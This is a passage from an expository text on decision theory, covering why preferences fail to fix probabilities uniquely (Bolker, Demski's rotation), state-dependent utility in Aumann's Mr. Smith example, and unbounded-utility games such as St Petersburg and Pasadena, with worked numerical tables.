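This is simpler in terms of the product Q(A) = P(A)V(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A or B), which equals P(A) + P(B), gives Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B). So P and Q both add over incompatible propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by Q/P. Unlike P, which is always positive, Q can be negative.

Since only the ranking by Q/P matters, we can mix P and Q with each other. Let

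P' = cQ + dP = P(cV + d) and Q' = aQ + bP.

Both new measures still add over incompatible propositions. The new desirability is Q'/P', which is

V' = (aV + b) / (cV + d).

For two propositions A and B, subtraction gives

V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / ((cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)).

This has the same sign as V(A) − V(B) if ad − bc is positive and cV + d is positive for every proposition. The second condition also keeps the new probabilities above zero. The proposition T that is true in every world must have probability 1, so cV(T) + d = 1. When c = 0, the probabilities don't change, and utility can change only by a positive affine transformation.

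Bolker also proved that no other changes are possible. This follows from the impartiality test, which depends only on preferences. If two equally good propositions have the same probability under P, they must therefore have the same probability under any other P' that fits. So the factor P'(A)/P(A) can depend only on how desirable A is, and we can write it as w(V(A)). Now suppose A and B are incompatible propositions, each with probability p, and C is a third proposition that is as good as "A or B" and has probability 2p. Then V(C) is halfway between V(A) and V(B). Since P' must give C and "A or B" the same probability, 2p·w(V(C)) = p·w(V(A)) + p·w(V(B)), so the factor for C is also halfway between the factors for A and B. A positive function that always sends midpoints to midpoints is a straight line, so w = cV + d. The same reasoning about Q' gives aV + b. Jeffrey credited the logician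 Kurt Gödel with suggesting this structure.

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe an academic, Eve, who is waiting to hear whether a journal will reject her paper, ask for a revision or accept it. The two representations of her preferences below use numbers from another of their examples.

| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
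| First probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First utilities | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second probabilities | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second utilities | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

The second pair comes from the first with a = 3/2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2. Under both pairs, Eve is indifferent between learning that the journal wants a revision and learning only that it doesn't. Under the first, "accepted or rejected" is an even chance of 0 or 1, so that news is worth 1/2, the same as a revision. Under the second, acceptance is three times as likely as rejection, and both pieces of news are worth 3/4.

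Suppose an editor, Alice, handles 60% of the papers that the journal accepts, 50% of those it sends back for revision and 40% of those it rejects, and Bob handles the rest. On the first representation, Alice and Bob are equally likely to handle Eve's paper, and the news that Alice has it is worth 0.57, against 0.43 for Bob. On the second, Alice is more likely, at 0.53 to 0.47, and the values are 0.80 and 0.70. Eve prefers Alice on both representations, but they differ on whether Alice is more likely than Bob. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a result by Villegas which implies that any two different probability functions representing the same preferences in this theory must rank some pair of propositions differently by likelihood.

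Eve's preferences are compatible with a range of probabilities. For cV + d to stay positive for utilities from 0 to 1, c must lie between −2 and 2, so the probability of acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3. The probability of revision stays at 1/3, because news of a revision is exactly as good as no news. Samet and Schmeidler call one probability function more optimistic than another if, for any two consequences, it makes the better one relatively more likely. They call a utility function more content if it assigns relatively less value to the last steps up to the best consequences. They prove that as the probabilities become more optimistic, the utilities must become more content. In Eve's case, as the probability of acceptance rises from 0 to 2/3, the utility of a revision rises from 0 to 1.

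### Bounds on desirability

The possible values of c depend on how far desirability extends in each direction. If we set V(T) = 0, then d = 1 and c must satisfy cV(A) > −1 for every A. If desirability has no upper limit, c can't be negative, because a sufficiently desirable proposition would make cV(A) fall below −1. If it has no lower limit, c can't be positive. So if V is unbounded in both directions, c = 0 and the probabilities are unique.

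For example, suppose all possible worlds are split into propositions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, with desirabilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, and B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with desirabilities −2, −4, −8 and so on. Aₙ and Bₙ each have probability 1.5/4^n, so the probabilities sum to 1. Even c = 0.001 is too large here, because B₁₀ has desirability −1,024 and would get a negative probability.

A bound on one side is enough to allow values of c other than 0. Suppose V can get arbitrarily close to −1 and has no upper limit. Then c can be anything from 0 to 1. With c = 1/2, a = 1 and b = 0, the new desirability V/(V/2 + 1) is bounded, since it lies between −2 and 2. A bounded function can also become unbounded. If V lies between −1 and 1 and gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, then c = −1 turns it into V/(1 − V), which has no upper limit.

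So when we can change the probabilities, whether utility is unbounded on one side depends partly on how we describe the preferences. Broome concludes that unboundedness "need not imply extreme desirability, whatever that might mean". Unboundedness on both sides depends on the preferences themselves, since no permitted change can remove it, but such preferences are hard to characterize. They have no best or worst proposition, but the same is true of some other preferences. Jeffrey gives an exact condition for them, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque".

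Desirability can be unbounded in this theory without giving any proposition an infinite value. In the example above, Aₙ contributes 2^n × 1.5/4^n = 1.5/2^n to the total, and these contributions sum to 1.5. A theory that allows any gamble would allow one that yields A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each would contribute 1, and the sum would be infinite. Jeffrey's agent never has to rank that gamble, because her propositions keep their own probabilities.

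This follows from the axioms. If Q(A) were infinite, "A or B" would be as good as A even when B was worse, which averaging forbids. For the same reason, no proposition can have probability zero. The result doesn't show that every unbounded utility function is safe, because an agent whose desirabilities grew as fast as her probabilities shrank would violate the axioms, and the theorem wouldn't apply to her. Whether unbounded desirability causes trouble therefore depends on the probabilities that come with it.

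### Nesov's pair of probabilities

In a 2009 online discussion of decision theory, Vladimir Nesov reached a similar result for a finite set of worlds. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change any preference, so we can make them all positive. We can then rescale them so that the expected utility of T is 1. Q is then positive everywhere and sums to 1, so it is a probability measure like P. Nesov called Q "shouldness".

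Adding 1/2 to Eve's first utilities gives 1/2, 1 and 3/2. Multiplying these by 1/3 gives a Q of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for rejection, revision and acceptance, and these are her probabilities in the second representation. The corresponding utilities, −1/V, are −2, −1 and −2/3. Revision is three quarters of the way from the lowest utility to the highest, as in the table.

The agent also updates both measures in the same way. When she learns B, she replaces P(A) with P(A and B)/P(B) and Q(A) with Q(A and B)/Q(B), and still ranks propositions by the ratio of Q to P. So we can't tell from how she updates which measure is the real probability. We can also mix the two measures, replacing P with αP + (1 − α)Q and Q with βP + (1 − β)Q. The ranking stays the same as long as α is larger than β and all the new values are positive.

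Some probabilities can't represent an agent's preferences, whatever utilities we choose. Nesov considers three worlds, a, b and c, and an agent who ranks a above b and b above c. If the worlds are equally probable, "a or c" is worth the average of u(a) and u(c), and "b or c" is worth the average of u(b) and u(c). Since u(a) is larger than u(b), she must prefer "a or c". If she prefers "b or c" instead, no utility function fits her preferences with equal probabilities.

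Other probabilities do fit. Nesov sets P to 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for the three worlds and Q to 1/4, 3/4 and 0, allowing a zero probability for simplicity. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 avoid the zero. Then "a or c" is worth 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, while "b or c" is worth 1/0.9, or about 1.1. World a is the best of the three, but it is so unlikely that, given "a or c", the probability of c is 0.8.

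Nesov took this to show that choosing a prior is already part of specifying an agent's preferences. One reader replied that the agent may never have to rank all of these sets, because only some of them correspond to actions she can take, and a uniform prior might fit her preferences among those. Nesov agreed that a given prior might fit but said nothing guarantees it.

### Rotating the probabilities

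In 2018, Abram Demski presented a geometric version of this idea, which he credited to Scott Garrabrant. It represents each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with P as the horizontal coordinate and Q as the vertical one. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the proposition's desirability, so better propositions have steeper arrows. When A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the vector sum of the arrows for A and B.

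Stretching the picture vertically changes the unit of utility. Adding a multiple of P to every Q adds a constant to utility. Rotating the picture is more surprising, because the probabilities then describe part of what the utilities described before. The arrows stay in the same order as long as they all still point to the right, meaning their probabilities stay positive.

In Demski's example, you can take a left or right path, and you are in one of two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to badlands (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a village (0.5). You don't yet know which path you will take, so let each of the four combinations of world and path have probability 0.25.

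An anticlockwise rotation by 30 degrees gives P' = 0.866P − 0.5Q and Q' = 0.5P + 0.866Q. For the golden city, P and Q are both 0.25, so P' is 0.0915, Q' is 0.3415 and the new desirability is 0.3415/0.0915 = 3.73. The new probabilities sum to 0.866, so we divide each by 0.866, which makes the city's probability 0.106. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
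|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The left path is still better. The gap between the paths in Left World has grown from 2 to 4. The gap in Right World has also grown, from 1 to about 1.45 (1.51 − 0.06), not the 0.9 that Demski gives. In the earlier formulas, the rotation has a = 1, b = 0.577, c = −0.577 and d = 1.

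The arrow for the golden city started at 45 degrees, so rotating the picture by 45 degrees would make it vertical and reduce its probability to zero. The arrow for the bandits sets the same limit in the other direction. If desirability is unbounded in both directions, some arrows are arbitrarily close to vertical at both the top and the bottom, and any rotation would push some of them past vertical, so the probabilities are unique. If there are such arrows only at the top, we can still rotate the picture clockwise.

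### Acts as evidence

Strangely, the rotation makes your choice evidence that you are in the world where that choice is wrong. Before the rotation, your path was independent of which world you were in. Afterwards, the probability of Right World given that you go left is 0.322/0.428, or about 75%, and the probability of Left World given that you go right is about 69%.

A reader objected that this makes no sense as a description of a decision, and asked how your choice could be correlated with a fact that you can't see and don't affect. The reader also asked where the probabilities of the paths come from, and why a decision should depend on them. Demski answered that the decision doesn't depend on them, because any probabilities for the paths lead to the same choice. He agreed that the correlation is weird, but said it follows from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Other axioms, such as Savage's,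 rule out the rotation, but he regards that as cheating.

The two descriptions fit the same preferences over propositions, as Demski says, but an agent who cares about what her acts cause can't treat them as interchangeable. Broome discusses a related problem, in which you and a twin who thinks like you must each be nice or nasty. You get 5 if both of you are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only you are nice. If there is a 90% chance that your twin does the same as you, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty only 1.6. Yet whatever your twin does, you do better by being nasty. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by its effects and not by what it is evidence for, conclude that you should be nasty. Broome thinks this may be a serious objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of how good it would be for something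 to be true, since you would be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to be nice.

The rotation creates a correlation of this kind. Suppose we change Demski's example so that Left World has a probability of 0.3, with both paths still equally likely in each world. Going left is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05 and going right is worth 0.05, so you should go right. After the same rotation, Jeffrey's formula still ranks the right path higher, by 0.65 to 0.51. But a causal decision theorist who took the rotated numbers at face value would ignore the correlation and use the overall probabilities of the two worlds, which are still 0.3 and 0.7. Going left would then be worth 0.3 × 3.73 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 1.16 and going right 0.98, so the theorist would go left.

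Someone who follows the causal rule therefore needs to know which probabilities are hers, and her preferences over propositions don't always determine this. If she is sure that her choice has no bearing on which world she is in, she can reject the rotated numbers, but then she is relying on a belief that we couldn't have recovered from those preferences alone.

### What would fix the probabilities

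One solution is to ask the agent which propositions she finds more likely, as well as which she prefers. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that such judgements can make the probabilities unique, as unbounded utility does. Often a single judgement is enough. If Eve tells us that Alice and Bob are equally likely to handle her paper, c must be 0, because any other value would make the better news more or less likely than the worse. This gives up on deriving belief from preference, but Joyce (1999), with Bolker's theorem in mind, argues that we shouldn't try to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational preference anyway.

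Samet and Schmeidler still use only preferences, but they consider more than one act. They start with "comprehensive states", which already include the consequence of what the agent has done. Eve has chosen a journal, so each state specifies whether the journal accepts her paper. She ranks events by how much she would like them to occur. Unlike Bolker, Samet and Schmeidler keep consequences in the theory, and we can identify those consequences from her ranking. Acceptance is a consequence for Eve if she considers every more detailed version of it, such as "accepted, with Alice as editor", just as good as acceptance, but considers some less specific event, such as "accepted or rejected", better or worse.

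With the act fixed, the ranking determines the probability of any event given a consequence, such as the chance that Alice was the editor given that the journal accepted the paper. It doesn't determine the probabilities of the consequences themselves, because the impartiality test only compares events that are equally good. But we can imagine an act that would lead to a revision both in the states where the actual journal accepts the paper and in those where it rejects it. The two sets of states are equally good under that act, so we can test whether they are equally likely.

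Samet and Schmeidler prove that exactly one probability function, with a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation, represents all the agent's rankings under different acts if those rankings meet three conditions. The rankings must agree on which events are negligible. If two acts have the same consequences throughout two events, their rankings must agree on which event is better. If two events are equally good under both of two acts, the rankings must agree on which event is more likely.

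The theorem needs every act that gives each consequence in some non-negligible set of states, though it doesn't need constant acts. For Eve, this includes acts that make her paper's fate depend on the weather in any way we like. Samet and Schmeidler suggest that we could learn about desirability from what people report about their lives, without observing choices. That seems plausible for a single fixed act, but reports about how Eve would feel under all these other acts would be much harder to get.

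*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) adds conditional prospects to Jeffrey's theory, such as "if it rains tomorrow, we cancel the trip". For Eve, "accepted or rejected" weights acceptance and rejection by her probabilities for them, so it is as good as a revision on both of her representations. The conditional "accepted if this coin lands heads, rejected if it lands tails" weights them equally, because heads has a probability of 1/2 on both representations. It is worth 1/2, which is as good as a revision on the first representation but worse on the second. If Eve doesn't care about the coin itself, we could therefore tell which representation is correct from her preference between the conditional and a revision.

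Bradley fixes the zero of desirability by setting V(T) = 0. The value of "if F, then G" is P(F) × (V(F and G) − V(F)), the gain from having G when F is true, weighted by the probability of F. If exactly one of several conditions must hold, the values of the corresponding conditionals add up. This gives Savage's formula for conditionals and Jeffrey's for disjunctions, so Bradley sees the two theories as parts of a single theory, each for a different kind of prospect. His theorem fixes the probabilities uniquely and desirability up to the choice of unit.

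Bradley needs strong assumptions for this result. There must be enough neutral propositions, much like Ramsey's, that are as likely as their negations. For any two propositions F and G, there must also be some further condition that makes F exactly as desirable as G. Another axiom requires that for any two prospects there is one whose desirability is the sum of theirs, and that for every prospect there is one whose desirability is equal in size and opposite in sign. Taken literally, this axiom makes desirability unbounded in both directions. In Bolker's theory, unbounded desirability among ordinary propositions would already fix the probabilities. Bradley says he could limit the axiom to prospects within certain bounds, but only with a much more complicated measurement theorem.

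Bradley takes the probability of "if F, then G" to be the probability of G given F. David Lewis and others proved that this leads to contradictions if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions, so Bradley gives up that logic for conditionals and applies the standard laws of probability only to factual propositions.

The coin that decides the fate of Eve's paper is the kind of gamble Jeffrey wanted to avoid. But Bradley only requires Eve to judge, from what she now believes, whether she would rather the gamble were true than some other prospect, not to imagine that someone offers it to her. He accepts that her choices will reflect such judgements only indirectly. He also lets the value of a consequence vary between states, so Eve may prefer one result to another if F is true and have the opposite preference if F is false. Savage's P3 rules this out, but in Bradley's theory the neutral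 propositions are enough to separate her beliefs from her desires.

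## Utility that depends on the state of the world, from 1971

Savage's theorem measures utility on one scale for all states. Robert Aumann objected to this in a letter that the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. If a prize such as money is worth less to an agent in some states, her bets can mislead us about her beliefs, even when they satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates.

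### Mr. Smith's bets

In Aumann's example, Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill, and an operation will either cure her or kill her. We offer him bets on the operation to learn how likely he thinks it is to succeed. But his wife's death might change what money is worth to him. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, supposes that x dollars have utility x for him if she lives, and considers four ways that utility might change if she dies.

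Mr. Smith might become cautious if the operation fails, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him, compared with x if it succeeds. Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, and he can win a prize by betting either on failure or on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the bet on the less likely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the less likely event. With a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on failure. His choice depends on the size of the prize, which violates P4.

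He might instead give up all worldly concerns and prefer less money to more. He would then violate P3 by preferring a ticket that never pays to one that pays a dollar if his wife dies, as if he thought her death less likely than an impossible event.

In both cases a violated postulate at least shows that something is wrong. The other two reactions satisfy all the postulates. If nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, he would pay nothing for a bet on failure, and Savage's method would give failure a probability of zero. If he would enjoy each dollar half as much, a dollar staked on success is worth 0.5 to him and a dollar staked on failure is worth 0.25. Savage's method then gives success a probability of 2/3, although we assumed he thinks the probability is 1/2.

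Savage answered Aumann much as he had dealt with the picnic. He described the consequence of winning a bet that the operation will fail as "$50 and the operation has failed", which differs from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that this reply requires Mr. Smith to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that it rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

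### Moving a factor from probability to utility

The trouble with the last two reactions is completely general. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(s,x) the utility of consequence x in that state. The expected utility of an act f is the sum of p(s)u(s,f(s)) over all states. Now choose any function g that gives each state a positive number and has a finite upper limit, and let E(g) be its expected value, the sum of p(s)g(s). Define

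p'(s) = p(s)g(s)/E(g) and u'(s,x) = u(s,x)E(g)/g(s).

The upper limit on g keeps E(g) finite, and dividing by E(g) makes the new probabilities sum to 1. When we multiply p'(s) by u'(s,x), both g(s) and E(g) cancel, leaving p(s)u(s,x). Every act therefore keeps its expected utility.

For example, suppose Mr. Smith's bets fit an even chance that the operation succeeds and a utility of x for x dollars, whatever happens to his wife. Let g be 4 if the operation succeeds and 1 if it fails, so that E(g) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

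| | Operation succeeds | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|
| First probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First utility of x dollars | x | x |
| Second probability | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Second utility of x dollars | 0.625x | 2.5x |

A bet that pays $60 if the operation succeeds and $20 if it fails is worth 30 + 10 = 40 on the first description. On the second, it is worth 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 50, which is also 40. A bet that pays $30 for success and $40 for failure is worth 35 on both. So we can't tell from his choices whether he gives the operation an even chance of success, or is fairly confident it will succeed but would need money four times as much without his wife, perhaps because he depends on her income.

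New evidence doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose he sees a scan result that is three times as likely if the operation will succeed as if it will fail. Bayes' rule raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 3:1 on the first description, and from 4:1 to 12:1 on the second. The utilities stay the same, so the two descriptions still imply the same choices.

In Jeffrey's theory, the factor that changes the probabilities must be a linear function of desirability, but here it can be any positive bounded function g of the state. It doesn't matter where the probabilities come from, so we can rescale a prior derived from programs in the same way. If there are infinitely many states and g gets arbitrarily close to zero, dividing a bounded utility function by g can make it unbounded without changing any choices.

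Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains how little an agent's choices reveal about her prior when utility can depend on the state. Suppose there are finitely many states and Savage's method gives each a positive probability. Any other prior that gives every state a positive probability will also fit her choices, with suitable utilities. Two people who bet very differently could both have a uniform prior and differ only in how much they value money in each state. We can't even be sure which states the agent considers impossible, since she would refuse to pay for a bet on a state either if she thought it impossible or if nothing mattered to her in it.

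The rescaling changes utility less than it changes probability. In each state that affects her choices, it multiplies all differences in utility by the same number, so the order and relative spacing of the consequences stay the same. But we can no longer compare utilities between states. *Local Expected Utility on Hilbert Spaces* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) proves a similar result for payoffs that unfold over time, where choices determine only the product of weight and utility unless we measure utility separately.

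### The convention behind Savage's unique probability

This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which covers only utility functions that depend on the consequence alone. Only the first description of Mr. Smith uses such a function. But the postulates concern only his choices, which are the same under both descriptions, so they can't be used to choose between the two.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, concludes that Savage's unique probability depends on a convention that constant acts have constant utility. He calls the convention "devoid of behavioral content" because no choice could refute it. Even if an agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and her choices satisfy Savage's postulates, we can't test whether the probabilities Savage assigns to her are the ones she has. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*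 extends Savage's approach to preferences that depend on events. The probabilities are again not unique, and the paper gives an economic reason for selecting one set.

Someone who only wants to predict bets could adopt the convention because it is simple. Karni replies that it can lead to wrong predictions when people influence the events they bet on. An insurer might describe a client's present choices correctly but wrongly separate the beliefs and utilities behind them. If new information then requires a new policy, the insurer could offer one that the client accepts but that doesn't give her the intended incentives.

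The convention also doesn't always pick out a single description. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli (2019) retells simply in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. Suppose also that an agent's utility is proportional to her money, and that she is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the government wins and one that pays a dollar if it loses. If we treat dollars as having constant utility, she gives each result a probability of 1/2. But a prize of one euro is worth twice as much to her if the government loses. If we instead offer her bets in euros and treat euros as having constant utility, Savage's method gives a win a probability of 1/3 and a loss a probability of 2/3.

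Her bets satisfy the postulates in both currencies, and in either one we can describe her with a state-independent utility function. We attribute different beliefs to her because in each case we assume that a different prize keeps its value across states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane concluded more generally that a language of preferences between acts cannot express the claim that utility is state-independent.

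Baccelli extends the criticism to Ramsey's coin. Indifference to swapping the prizes shows that heads has a probability of 1/2 only if each prize is worth the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the election case, the agent is indifferent to swapping dollar prizes but not euro prizes, so we can't use the test without already knowing which prizes keep their value.

Samet and Schmeidler state the assumption explicitly as an axiom that further details about the state never make a consequence better or worse. We could test this by asking Mr. Smith whether he would rather learn that he has $50 and his wife is alive or that he has $50 and she is dead. We can't infer his answer from his bets, because none of them affects whether she lives.

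### Preferences under stated probabilities

One way to recover beliefs is to measure utility in each state separately. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind explored this approach in the 1980s, and Baccelli explains it through a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler. Besides his real bets, Mr. Smith ranks hypothetical lotteries over complete outcomes. One lottery might give a 70% chance that the operation succeeds and he has $50, and a 30% chance that it fails and he has $100. He takes these chances as given, so his own beliefs about the operation don't affect how he ranks the lotteries.

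In one version of the example, Mr. Smith would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death. In his real bets, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 to him if it depends on success and 0.25 if it depends on failure. Each number is the product of a probability and a utility. In the hypothetical lotteries, he finds a 10% chance of an extra dollar with his wife alive as good as a 10% chance of two extra dollars with her dead. A dollar therefore has a utility of 1 if she is alive and 1/2 if she is dead. Dividing 0.5 by 1 and 0.25 by 1/2 gives a probability of 0.5 for each result, which matches his beliefs.

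This method avoids the contradictory acts in Savage's reply to Aumann, because no lottery gives Mr. Smith a living wife in a state where she has died. It also helps when he seems to ignore any money he would receive if the operation fails. If he still cares about money in hypothetical lotteries where she dies, his real bets must reflect a belief that she will survive. If he is indifferent in those lotteries too, then nothing would matter to him after her death, and we still can't find the probability that she dies.

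The theorem assumes that Mr. Smith's hypothetical preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that they agree with his real preferences about what is better within each state. It also requires him to rank lotteries that give the operation different chances of success. Baccelli doubts that such rankings have any meaning in terms of choice. If two lotteries both give the operation a 70% chance, we can ask what Mr. Smith would choose if he believed that. But if one gives it a 70% chance and the other 20%, he would have to choose which belief to have, and nobody makes choices like that. Baccelli accepts this problem because he thinks any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

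### Events the agent can influence

Drèze took a different approach in 1961, starting from a second problem with bets. Suppose we want to know how good an archer thinks he is, and offer him $100 if he misses a target. He can miss on purpose. Economists call this moral hazard, and most theories of betting assume that it doesn't occur. Drèze instead allowed the agent to influence events. He dropped Anscombe and Aumann's assumption that it doesn't matter whether a lottery takes place before or after the state is known. An archer would like to know before he shoots whether the prize is for hitting or for missing.

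Influence can make the probabilities unique because each one we infer has to fit several situations at once. Suppose the archer hits with probability 0.6 when he is trying to and 0.1 when he is trying to miss. Any other description must multiply the probability of a hit by some factor r and the probability of a miss by some factor t, and divide the utilities by the same factors. The new probabilities must still sum to 1 in both situations:

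0.6r + 0.4t = 1 and 0.1r + 0.9t = 1.

The only solution is r = t = 1, so there is no other description. Mr. Smith has no influence over the operation, which leaves only the equation 0.5r + 0.5t = 1. This has many solutions, including r = 1.6 and t = 0.4, which give the probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 in the table.

Baccelli proves a general version of this result. With n states, n sets of probabilities are enough if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The proof assumes that influencing events doesn't itself lower utility, or always lowers it by the same amount, so the archer mustn't find aiming well more tiring than missing. It also assumes that the utility of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which act led to it. Without that assumption, we could choose new factors for each act and the problem would return.

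In Karni's theory, an agent's actions, such as going on a diet, change the chances of effects, such as a heart attack. She can also bet on the effects, for example by buying insurance, and may receive information, such as a cholesterol test result, before she acts. Karni looks for bets whose payoffs exactly make up for the effects. If an insurance policy paid just enough after a heart attack to leave her exactly as well off as without one, a bad test result would give her no new reason to diet. We could recognise such a policy from her choices, because while she holds it, new information doesn't change how strongly she prefers one action to another. These bets replace Savage's constant acts and let Karni derive a unique set of probabilities for each action.

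This improves on assuming that constant acts have constant utility, but it places strong conditions on the agent's preferences. For each effect, how she values additional money must not depend on her action or on what she has learned. She must place no value on information she cannot use. For each effect, there must also be an amount of money that would compensate her, which is implausible when the effect is a fatal heart attack.

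Some decision theorists concluded that choices can reveal an agent's beliefs only when the agent has influence. Baccelli disagrees, because the same equations can arise without it. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks the operation's chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.6, and judges each bet by the probability in this range that makes it look worst. He then uses 0.3 for bets on success and 0.6 for bets on failure. The equations 0.3r + 0.7t = 1 and 0.6r + 0.4t = 1 again have only one solution, r = t = 1, so his choices determine the range.

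This doesn't help with agents who maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities, because we never get a second equation from their choices. For other agents, the range we find may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as their beliefs. Baccelli himself considers it a failure of the whole approach that choices can reveal some kinds of beliefs but not others.

### Betting rates for money

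Robert Nau thinks we don't need to separate belief from utility. In a model he presented in 2005, the agent assigns a value to money in each state, and this value combines how likely the state is with how much she would want the money there. We can observe her risk-neutral probabilities, which are the rates at which she would make small bets for money.

Suppose a farmer thinks a drought has a probability of 0.2, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her in a drought as in a normal year. For a small ticket that pays a dollar in a drought, she would pay up to

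(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6/1.4,

or about 43 cents. Her risk-neutral probability of drought is therefore 0.43. This is the earlier rescaling with g equal to the marginal value of money, so someone who gave a drought a probability of 0.43 and valued money equally in all years would make the same small bets.

We can update this number by Bayes' rule without knowing what she really believes. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a drought as before a normal year. Her risk-neutral odds of drought were 3 to 4, so they become 6 to 4, and she will now pay up to 60 cents for the ticket. Calculating from her beliefs gives the same answer. She believed the odds of drought were 1 to 4. They become 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3, and (1/3 × 3) / (1/3 × 3 + 2/3) is also 0.6. Nau requires only that, once it is settled whether there will be a drought, she doesn't care about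 the forecast for its own sake and can't influence it.

Risk-neutral probabilities are enough to predict which small bets the farmer will accept, and Nau can find them without constant acts or counterfactual preferences. But they change with her finances. If she buys so much insurance that a dollar is worth the same to her in all years, her betting rate falls from 43 cents to 20 cents, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

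Baccelli objects that this gives up on finding out what people believe, which is sometimes what we need to know. In his version of Aumann's example, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. His betting rate on her survival could be low because he expects her to die or because he would have little use for money if she lived. Nau had already accepted in 2001 that bets can't settle such a question. He wrote that "true" probability makes sense only as a basic concept, and that we can learn it only from what people tell us.

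## Why unbounded utility makes choice ill-defined: from the St Petersburg game to recent theorems

An agent's bets may not determine her beliefs and desires, and even if we knew both exactly, we might be unable to tell what she should choose. If an option has infinitely many possible outcomes and utility is unbounded, the sum that defines its expected utility may have no finite value. The oldest example is the St Petersburg coin-tossing game from the eighteenth century.

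### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, she wins a prize with utility 2^n, which is 2 if the first toss lands tails, 4 if the coin lands heads and then tails, 8 if it lands heads twice and then tails, and so on. The chance of winning the nth prize is 1/2^n, so the game's expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

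which grows without limit. Daniel Bernoulli described the game in 1738 and credited it to Nicolaus Bernoulli.

Every prize is finite, yet an agent who maximises expected utility should prefer the game to any of them. For example, she should give up a guaranteed prize worth 1,000 to play, although her chance of winning more than that is 1 in 512.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, points out that if we give the game an infinite value, adding 1 to every prize makes the game clearly better but leaves its value unchanged. A one-in-a-million chance of playing would also have the same value as the game itself. Other games have no expected utility at all, finite or infinite.

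| Game | Prize after n tosses | Running total of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 2^n | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... |
| Sweetened | 2^n + 1 | 1.5, 2.75, 3.88, 4.94, ... |
| Alternating | (−2)^n | −1, 0, −1, 0, ... |
| Pasadena | −(−2)^n / n | 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, ... |

The total for the alternating game never settles on a value. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek discussed in 2004, the total depends on the order in which we add the terms. It approaches 0.69 in the original order and 1.04 if we add two gains for every loss. Other orders can produce any number we like, even though the prizes and their chances stay the same.

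Bernoulli's prizes were sums of money, and he pointed out that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Suppose the utility of a prize is its logarithm to base 2, so that doubling the money adds 1 to its utility. A prize of 2^n ducats then has utility n, and the game has an expected utility of 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... = 2, which is the utility of four ducats for certain.

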